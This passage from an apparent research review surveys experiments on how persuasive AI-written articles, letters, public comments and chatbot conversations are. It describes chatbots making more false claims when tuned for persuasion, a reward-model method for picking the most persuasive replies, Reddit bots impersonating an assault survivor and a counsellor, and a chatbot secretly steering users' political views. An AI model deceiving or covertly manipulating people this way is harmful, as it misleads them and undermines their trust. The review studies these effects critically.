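One journal's experience resembles the first row. In an essay, *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, one of its editors reports that desk rejections rose to 75 per cent, but the workload increased only slightly because the bad papers were easy to recognise. The editor then asks what will happen when such papers become good enough to pass peer review.

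The third row may already be closer to the truth in some fields. In *The unwritten and the unread*, the law scholar Sag describes reading 60 to 80 submissions to two academic meetings in a year. Only one seemed to be pure AI slop, but many showed signs of AI drafting, and Sag found that competent prose made weak papers harder to spot.

More desk rejections also hurt honest authors. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, reports that *TACL*, a leading computational linguistics journal, desk-rejects two-thirds of its submissions in some months. A second editor checks each decision unless the paper was rejected only for breaking the formatting rules. Reiter, an editor-in-chief there, sees no obligation to give feedback on papers that are machine-written or that people wrote only to improve their CVs. If an editor mistakes a beginner's clumsy paper for one of these, the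 beginner could lose the comments that would have helped most.

Both approaches could disadvantage researchers who write poor English. If they submit their own prose, an editor who follows Munger's advice may reject it as badly written, but if they have a model polish it, a detector may flag it as machine-written.

A third approach is to test the authors. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the editor of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has asked authors basic questions about their own papers, such as what a symbol means or which part of the paper supports a claim in the abstract. Authors who know their work can answer in minutes, whatever software they used to write it, but someone who submits dozens of generated papers would have to study each one. Authors could have a model answer written questions. A live conversation would make cheating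 harder but take more of the editor's time.

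## Experiments with single articles, arguments and letters

In many experiments on machine-written text, participants read one text, with no chance to reply, and then say whether they believe it or what they think about the issue. People who come across a news story or a political argument usually can't question its author either.

### GPT-2 and the North Korean ship

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, ran three experiments of this kind in 2019. They used the versions of GPT-2 with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the team early access to the models.

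In the first experiment, Kreps and colleagues gave each model the opening sentence or two of a New York Times story about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and the model wrote the rest. About 1,500 people, recruited through a website that pays for small tasks, read either the original or one of the generated stories and rated its credibility. Readers found the smallest model's stories much less credible than the original. Kreps and colleagues report that readers rated stories from the two larger models about as credible as the original, and in one case more credible.

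The team had picked the most convincing stories by hand. Their *Appendix* (2020) quotes a rejected story that drifts from the ship to Easter cakes and chocolate chip pancakes. Some mistakes still reached participants. One story gave DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* reports that readers often noticed errors like this and still took the stories for real news.

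Hand-picking also made it hard to compare the models, since only a few selected stories represented each one. To address this, OpenAI generated 300 stories per model from the same opening sentence for the third experiment, and used a short program to remove advertisements and unfinished sentences. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4 each. The researchers converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10. Solaiman and colleagues reported averages of 6.07 for the smallest of the three models, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. The gap between the smallest and largest models equals a little over a quarter of a point per question, on average.

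The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI took this into account when deciding whether to release the largest. But the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 0.19. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2, two groups of 200 would give a standard error of 0.2 for the difference.

In the remaining experiment, the researchers tested whether a credible story changes people's opinions. They gave 1,506 people a story about a caravan of Central American migrants. It was either a real article from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press or Fox News, or GPT-2's continuation of one, with or without a warning that it might contain false or AI-generated content. Democrats found the Huffington Post's version most credible and Republicans Fox's, though they weren't told the source. None of the stories changed attitudes to immigration.

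The real articles didn't change readers' views either, so the result may have more to do with most Americans already having a view on immigration than with GPT-2. The experiment was also small for its purpose, with only about 167 readers for each of the nine versions of the story. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between two such groups would extend more than 6 points on either side of the estimate.

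*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not distinguish real Twitter users' tweets from those written by GPT-3, a model OpenAI introduced in 2020. They recognised false tweets as false slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them, with an average score of 0.89 compared with 0.92 for human-written ones.

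### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles written by GPT-3 with articles written by professional propagandists. They took six English-language articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. For each article, they gave GPT-3 the one or two sentences that made the main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. They kept three outputs per topic and rejected only those that were too long or too short.

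In December 2021, 8,221 US adults said whether they agreed with the main point on four of the six topics without reading anything about them. These answers were the control data. The participants then read an article on each of the other two topics and answered the same question.

| What participants had read | Agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
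| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of GPT-3's three articles on each topic, from better-written prompts | 52.7% |

The last row overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers used the participants' own answers to identify the best articles. Suppose three equally persuasive articles each have 400 readers, about 46 per cent of whom agree. The standard error for each article is 2.5 points, and the highest of the three results will exceed the true figure by about 2 points on average through luck alone. A propagandist would also have to pay for a test like this before knowing which article to use.

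The unselected articles are more informative. Of the 18, 16 (89 per cent) made the intended point. Musser had estimated that a language model would save a propagandist money if about 25 per cent of its drafts were usable. That estimate was for short posts rather than articles, and an article can make its point and still be unusable for other reasons, but 89 per cent is far above 25 per cent.

A rise of 19 points seems very large compared with the caravan experiment, which found no change in opinion. One reason for the difference is the choice of topics. Few Americans would have had a firm opinion on whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border, and someone who has just read a news article reporting that it had may well tick "agree". Another reason is that the measure is the percentage of readers who agree. A reader who moves from "neither agree nor disagree"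 to "agree" counts in full, but moves only 25 points on a 100-point scale. If 19 per cent of readers did that and nobody else changed, average opinion would rise by less than 5 points.

The original propaganda was also a low standard to meet. It contained typing and grammatical errors, and only 38.7 per cent of its readers found it trustworthy. GPT-3 could do the work of these particular writers, which is what matters to a propagandist, but the experiment did not compare it with skilled writers.

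### Policy arguments by models and by ordinary people

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) used openly political arguments instead. In three preregistered experiments in late 2022, 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message of around 200 words, and rated it again. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote some of the messages. In two of the experiments, other participants read arguments by members of the public, who competed for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive one. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

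The model's messages raised support for a ban on smoking in public places by 3.6 points, and the human ones raised it by 3.4. On a ban on assault weapons, the model's messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human ones by 2.4. The researchers could not distinguish the model's effect from the human writers' in either comparison, but the 95 per cent intervals for smoking allowed for a gap of up to about 2 points in either direction, which is large relative to effects of this size. The third experiment, which covered four policies including a carbon tax and had no human writers, found an effect of 3.2 points.

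In the experiment on assault weapons, 94 per cent of those who read the model's messages thought a person had written them. But in the two experiments with human writers, readers noticed a difference in style, rating the model's arguments as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human ones as using stories more.

The model's messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. The researchers estimated that someone whose support began at 80 out of 100 moved about 2.5 points further than someone who began at 30. Human-written messages showed no such pattern. This analysis was not one of the team's main tests, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that some of the effect came from strengthening existing support rather than winning over opponents.

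### Tailoring a message to its reader

A campaign could use a model to send every reader a different argument. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether this would make its messages more persuasive. They built a web application that passed participants' details to GPT-4 during the survey. The 8,587 participants gave their age, occupation, religion, party and six other details. For most of them, GPT-4 then wrote about 200 words in favour of one of four policy positions, using between one and nine of those details. Others received a generic message or one tailored to the wrong details, and a control group received no message.

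The generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 points on average, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. Overall, the gap between generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, but on sanctions against China the generic message was clearly better, moving opinion by 11.9 points compared with 7.3. Each extra detail given to GPT-4 added an estimated 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

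Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have predicted the beliefs of different groups inaccurately, or may have predicted the average member's beliefs accurately but written to a stereotype. A model told that its reader is a 60-year-old Catholic plumber can predict what such people tend to think, but that reader may think something else. The best arguments for a policy may also be the same for nearly everyone.

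Hackenburg and Margetts tested one model with one style of prompt. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that the result should not be treated as conclusive, and said they expected other experiments to find an advantage for tailored messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage from either customising messages or letting people interact with the model. Even if tailoring doesn't make messages more persuasive, a propagandist may still want thousands of different versions, because platforms can easily spot accounts that post identical text.

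### Diminishing returns to model size

The largest experiment with single messages tested whether bigger models persuade better. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US policy positions. Twenty-two were open-weight models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, which the team further trained in the same way to follow instructions. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models in spring 2024, when the experiment took place. Each of the 25,982 participants read either one message, written by a model or a person, or no message.

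If one model has $N_1$ parameters and another has $N_2$, the planned analysis puts the expected difference between their persuasive effects, in percentage points, at

$$1.26\,\ln\frac{N_2}{N_1}$$

A tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds 2.9 points, whatever the starting size. That gain takes nine billion extra parameters for a model that starts with one billion, and 900 billion for one that starts with 100 billion.

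The researchers then tried other curves and found that one that levels off fitted slightly better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive than the 300 billion model. The formula above would give 2.9 and 5.8 points. When the researchers used each curve to predict the results of a model left out of the fit, the average errors were close, at 1.40 for the flatter curve and 1.47 for the original, so the evidence that gains from larger models shrink is much stronger than the evidence that those gains have nearly run out.

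Larger models were probably more persuasive mainly because their messages more often met the basic requirements of the task. The researchers checked whether each message was legible, on topic and on the assigned side of the argument. After they controlled for this, model size no longer predicted persuasion. The smallest models often failed these checks, whereas GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores. The researchers did not assign these qualities at random, so something else that comes with size could explain the result.

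Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters that can run on a good home computer, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, which the team had chosen because they had persuaded people in an earlier study. A propagandist writing such messages in 2024 without access to the best commercial models would have lost little by switching to a free one. Musser found that monitoring hosted models achieves least in that situation.

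These 2024 results come from models with no specific training in persuasion. Newer training methods could make a model more persuasive without making it larger. Hackenburg and colleagues also thought that larger models might have abilities that a 200-word message is too short to show but that might appear in conversation.

### Reading in a survey and reading elsewhere

As in most survey experiments, paid participants read the text and heard no opposing argument. Researchers often excluded people who failed attention checks, and Goldstein and colleagues dropped anyone who finished in under three minutes. Participants gave their opinions almost immediately after reading, before they could forget the text.

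Together, these differences from ordinary reading can make an article's effect much smaller. Suppose an article moves its readers by 6 points, one adult in fifty reads it, and half the effect fades within a month. Average opinion among all adults would then have moved by 0.06 points. An opposing campaign could cancel even that with its own article, since it can use the same models. Goldstein similarly warned the journalist Hanks against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

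Someone exposed to a real campaign may see dozens of articles rather than one. None of these experiments measured what a tenth article adds. It might reinforce the first nine, or it might add nothing because the reader has already heard the argument.

These experiments are better evidence of how human and machine writers compare than of how large the effects are. Making people read to the end inflates the effect of both a propagandist's article and GPT-3's. If the two are about equally persuasive under those conditions, there is no obvious reason why readers who can click away would strongly prefer the propagandist's. The comparison could still be misleading if platforms could remove one kind much more easily than the other.

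### Comments to a government agency

Persuasion experiments have little bearing on text sent to officials, who may take it as evidence of what the public wants. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike, and received 22 million. About 77 per cent supported repeal, according to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019). After researchers removed the likely fakes, about 800,000 comments remained, and the vast majority supported net neutrality.

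More than 21 million of the comments showed signs of having been made from search-and-replace templates, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*. Some may have come from real people who had agreed to send a form letter. As with SCIgen's papers, the repeated wording made these comments easy to find.

Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, showed that a language model could remove that clue. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), Weiss had seen how much time advocacy groups spent collecting good comments from real constituents, and wanted agencies to understand how easily a program could imitate those comments. Weiss targeted a consultation on Idaho's request to be exempt from some rules of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low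 incomes.

In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes a program that submitted 1,001 comments, stopping once they made up more than half of all those received. Weiss then formally withdrew them. Each comment was different and 75 to 100 words long. People who later tried to sort a sample into human-written and machine-written comments could not tell them apart, and all of them thought a person had written one of the program's comments.

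Weiss's program did not need to change anybody's mind. If an agency has *n* real comments and a share *a* of them are on the leading side, the number of fakes needed to bring the other side level is

$$n(2a-1)$$

Fewer than 1,001 other people had commented on Idaho's request. If 800 of 1,000 real comments had opposed it and 200 had supported it, adding 600 fake supporting comments would have made opinion look evenly divided. Dividing real opinion evenly would have meant changing the minds of 300 of the 800 opponents, and no message in the experiments above came close to persuading that share of opponents on a contested policy.

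The GW Regulatory Studies Center (January 2023) argued that ChatGPT was unlikely to create new problems for public comments, given agencies' existing safeguards and practices. The net neutrality case partly supports this, since crude templates had already produced more than 21 million comments. US agencies also don't have to do what most commenters want. They are supposed to weigh the arguments, so a thousand comments that make the same argument should count for little more than one.

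That defence works less well when every comment is worded differently. Software can group copies of a form letter in seconds, whereas staff may have to read differently worded letters to find that they all make the same point. Journalists and politicians also quote the totals, whatever weight the agency gives them.

### Letters to legislators

Elected officials have more reason than agencies to count letters, since the writers may vote. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators' offices would treat machine-written letters like those from people. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote half of them and GPT-3 wrote the other half, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote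 to Elected Politicians*.

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that reply rates for the students' letters and GPT-3's differed by only 2 percentage points overall, and not at all on three of the six issues. The gap hardly matters for a campaign. If offices answered 20 per cent of the students' letters and 18 per cent of GPT-3's, a campaign would need 100 GPT-3 letters to get as many replies as 90 student letters.

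The people who handled this mail did not know they were in an experiment and could ignore the letters, so the result is better evidence about real behaviour than a survey would be. Replies are still a limited measure, because an office may send a standard answer to every letter without forming a view of what voters think, or add a letter to its tally without replying. The experiment shows that GPT-3's letters usually passed as ordinary mail, but not whether they changed any legislator's vote.

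Bai and colleagues warn about letters from invented constituents, but they also point out that a model can help real people who struggle to put their views into words. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text cannot separate these two uses, because a model wrote both kinds of letter. The legislator needs to know whether the sender exists, lives in the district and holds the opinion. An office that discounts any letter that sounds like a chatbot will ignore some of its own voters.

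## Experiments with persuasive conversation

Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to a reader's doubts. In the three experiments of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 76,977 British adults, and used 19 models and 707 political positions, balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning.

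Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one policy from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then had a typed conversation with a model that the researchers had told to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

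### Talking compared with reading

Some participants read a 200-word message instead. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved it 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues found 6.9 points from the message and another 3.6 from conversation. In both cases, the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation and took only about a minute to read, so a campaign that can get only a minute of people's time can still achieve much of the effect with text. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear gain from interaction, but their experiments were smaller.

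A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 per cent of the original persuasive effect remained in one group and 42 per cent in another.

Conversation can also change how people see a candidate. Before three national elections, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one side or the other, as Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. The American experiment involved 2,306 people in late August and early September 2024, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. One that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

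In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for one candidate moved the other side's voters by about 10 points. Americans moved least, possibly because most had held firm views of Trump for years.

### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the models separately, so their results show which ones matter most. The gains below are in percentage points.

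| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A second model to pick the most persuasive reply, for open-weight models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, for commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
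| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Persuasiveness rose more steadily with computing power than in the single-message experiment, where the gains shrank as models grew. In the conversation experiment, a curve that levels off predicted the results no better than a straight line. But the relationship was clear only among open-weight models that the team had given the same conversational training. Among commercial models, differences in post-training obscured any effect of size.

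The two versions of GPT-4o illustrate how much post-training can matter. They were probably the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed.

They also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. In one method, they trained open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. It works like this:

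1. The participant writes a message.
2. The persuading model drafts at least 12 different replies.
3. The reward model reads the conversation so far and predicts how far each reply would move the participant's opinion.
4. The program sends the reply with the highest score, and the process starts again with the next message.

The researchers trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations, each with a record of how much the participant's opinion had changed.

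Its predictions do not have to be very good. If the true effects of the possible replies have a standard deviation of *σ* points, and the predictions have a correlation of *r* with those effects, then picking the best-scored of 12 replies gains, on average,

$$1.63\,r\,\sigma$$

points per turn, assuming that both follow a normal distribution. With *σ* at 1 point and *r* at only 0.2, the gain is a third of a point per reply. Over seven replies, that would add up to 2.3 points, the same as the gain in the table. The formula also fits the researchers' suggestion for why the method did less for commercial models. Those models' drafts may resemble one another more closely, which makes *σ* small and leaves little to choose between.

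The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service, chose the small model's replies. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI altogether would need an open-weight model that could do this job as well. They would also need the data. At £12 an hour, which the group paid participants in later experiments, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000. A government could easily afford that, but many of the small groups in Goldstein and colleagues' forecast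 could not.

People who want to train persuasive models could avoid the cost of collecting data if somebody published a suitable dataset. In their 2026 paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, does not allow them to share the rest, partly because others could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects to train persuasive models.

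Personal information made the models little more persuasive, as in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment with single messages. The team tried giving the models participants' initial ratings and written explanations, and later their age, party and other details. No method increased persuasion by more than 1 point. Participants also tell a chatbot what they think as they talk, so models that weren't given this information may soon have learned the most useful parts of it.

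### The number of claims and their accuracy

Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible worked better than some well-known techniques, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds. The most persuasive of the eight instructions was to use facts and evidence. It led the newer GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

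Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight instructions, its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The wider set of experimental conditions gives firmer support, since the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in the conditions' persuasive effects. Lin and colleagues tested the idea more directly by preventing a model from using facts, which Waldron reports made it far less persuasive.

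Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with a model that could search the web, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version of GPT-4o than for the older one, and using the reward model with open-weight models lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Training on past conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not clearly make models more persuasive.

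Losses in accuracy add up when a developer optimises the model, training and instructions for persuasion. The researchers looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive based on these three factors. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conversations. Someone in one of the most persuasive conversations would therefore have seen six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

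False claims do not seem to be what persuades people, since conditions with more of them were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author of the work, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied.

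In all three countries, Lin and colleagues' chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the researchers had told the chatbots to be truthful.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a model made people believe less in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts (2026)* describes attempts to find out why. The effect persisted when participants knew that the model's purpose was to persuade them, when the model wrote half as much, and when it sent one tailored message instead of having a conversation. The effect weakened greatly only when the model left out factual evidence and arguments.

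People who believe conspiracy theories respond to evidence, which is encouraging, but they may also respond to false evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a later paper by Costello's team in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

Comparing AI with ordinary people reveals little about whether it could replace skilled campaigners. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, published in June 2026 and revised that November, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts. They ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. In the first three, which covered ten British policy questions, the researchers instructed the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue with information.

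| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Among the best of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
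| 19 professional canvassers | Had the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate experiment, in which the AI did slightly better than its overall average.

All but the first group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged £8 to £10 and would have been £15 if they had matched the AI. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. Low pay and lack of practice therefore seem unlikely to explain the gap. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to people, depending on the group.

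The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and review their own conversations, seeing how far each had moved opinion and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more factual claims. The debaters' effect on opinion rose by only 1 point (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

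Limiting the AI's speed and length worked much better. When the researchers held some models to the debaters' usual pace and length, about 92 seconds and 55 words per reply, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it writes and how fast, but the researchers changed both together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes.

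Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed and length matter because they let the AI fit in more claims. Slowing the AI down cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well across human and AI groups. The coached debaters don't fit this explanation well. Their 54 per cent increase amounted to 1.6 claims, so they made only four or five per conversation, yet they persuaded as well as an AI that made 12. They may have picked better claims, or done something else well that counting claims doesn't measure.

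The human persuaders also had some handicaps. They could not type while waiting for a reply, and nobody could copy and paste, whereas a real campaigner could paste in prepared answers. The results cover only typed conversation between strangers, and a canvasser on the doorstep or a trusted friend might be more persuasive.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Their conversation partner was either Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve, or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of a small windfall is easier than giving one's own money, so the result may not carry over to larger gifts. About four and a half months later, when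 participants got another £1 to share, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

Opinions on policy had also mostly drifted back. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. An effect that lasts this long is unlikely to be mere politeness towards the researchers, but a campaign that wanted to keep most of the initial gain would have to talk to people again or reach them shortly before they vote.

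### The covert experiment on Reddit

Everyone in these experiments knew they were taking part in research. Researchers from the University of Zurich avoided this problem by not telling participants about their experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025, checking the comments before posting them.

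On this forum, someone who posts an opinion can award a "delta" to a commenter who has changed or seriously challenged it. The Decoder reports that the bots' 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. The headline claim, which appears in PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, was that the bots' comments were three to six times as persuasive as human comments.

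That figure is much weaker evidence than the experiments above. A delta does not show how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted. People who post on the forum have asked for counterarguments, so they may be unusually open to them. The comparison with human comments was also unfair, since some of those comments may have been quick remarks not meant to earn a delta.

Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. How this affected the results depends on how the researchers counted comments that few people could see.

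The bots' lies also complicate the findings. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that they posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers who awarded a delta may have been persuaded by the writer's supposed experience rather than by the argument, so the experiment is better evidence about impersonation than about reasoning.

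The same lies made the experiment wrong, whatever it found. Forum users had not agreed to take part, and some may have sympathised with or confided in an invented victim. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, called the experiment plainly unethical. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported that the moderators also called it unnecessary, because OpenAI had already tested models with data from the forum without experimenting on its users.

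Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university also announced an investigation, and Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action. The researchers decided not to publish their results, so others have little means of checking them.

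### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Covert persuasion can be studied with consent. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited American voters who knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, but did not know its topic. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

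For eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against the first group's existing views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Its instructions allowed it to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, when the conversation had already turned to a topic such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

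Eight weeks of hidden argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation changed it by 21 points. These figures reflect people who began or stopped supporting the payment. Average opinion on the researchers' five-point scale moved by 0.05 with the hidden argument and 0.49 with the open conversation, or about 1.2 and 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The open conversation was therefore about as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and the hidden argument was about a tenth as persuasive as the open conversation.

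Part of the difference arose because many people never saw the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share reached 60 per cent by the end. Attributing the whole effect to people who saw their assigned argument doubles the estimate from 0.034 standard deviations to 0.068, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

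Another part of the difference may come from the effect fading over time. A quarter of the people who answered the final survey had given the chatbot an opportunity to mention basic income in the previous 24 hours. For them, the comparable estimate was 0.14, about double again. The obvious possible explanation for the remaining gap between 0.14 and 0.36, a factor of about two and a half, is the length of the argument. In conversations that mentioned basic income, the hidden version devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 for the open version.

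These three factors multiply to give the full tenfold difference, but their individual sizes are rough estimates. People with a recent opening were not chosen at random, so Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal. Another of their results also suggests that small doses do not accumulate. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings met the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

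Poor instructions or a weak model are less likely explanations, because the method worked better when people talked about the topic. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues had given the chatbot similar hidden instructions to speak well of social media and had paid participants to discuss that subject. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

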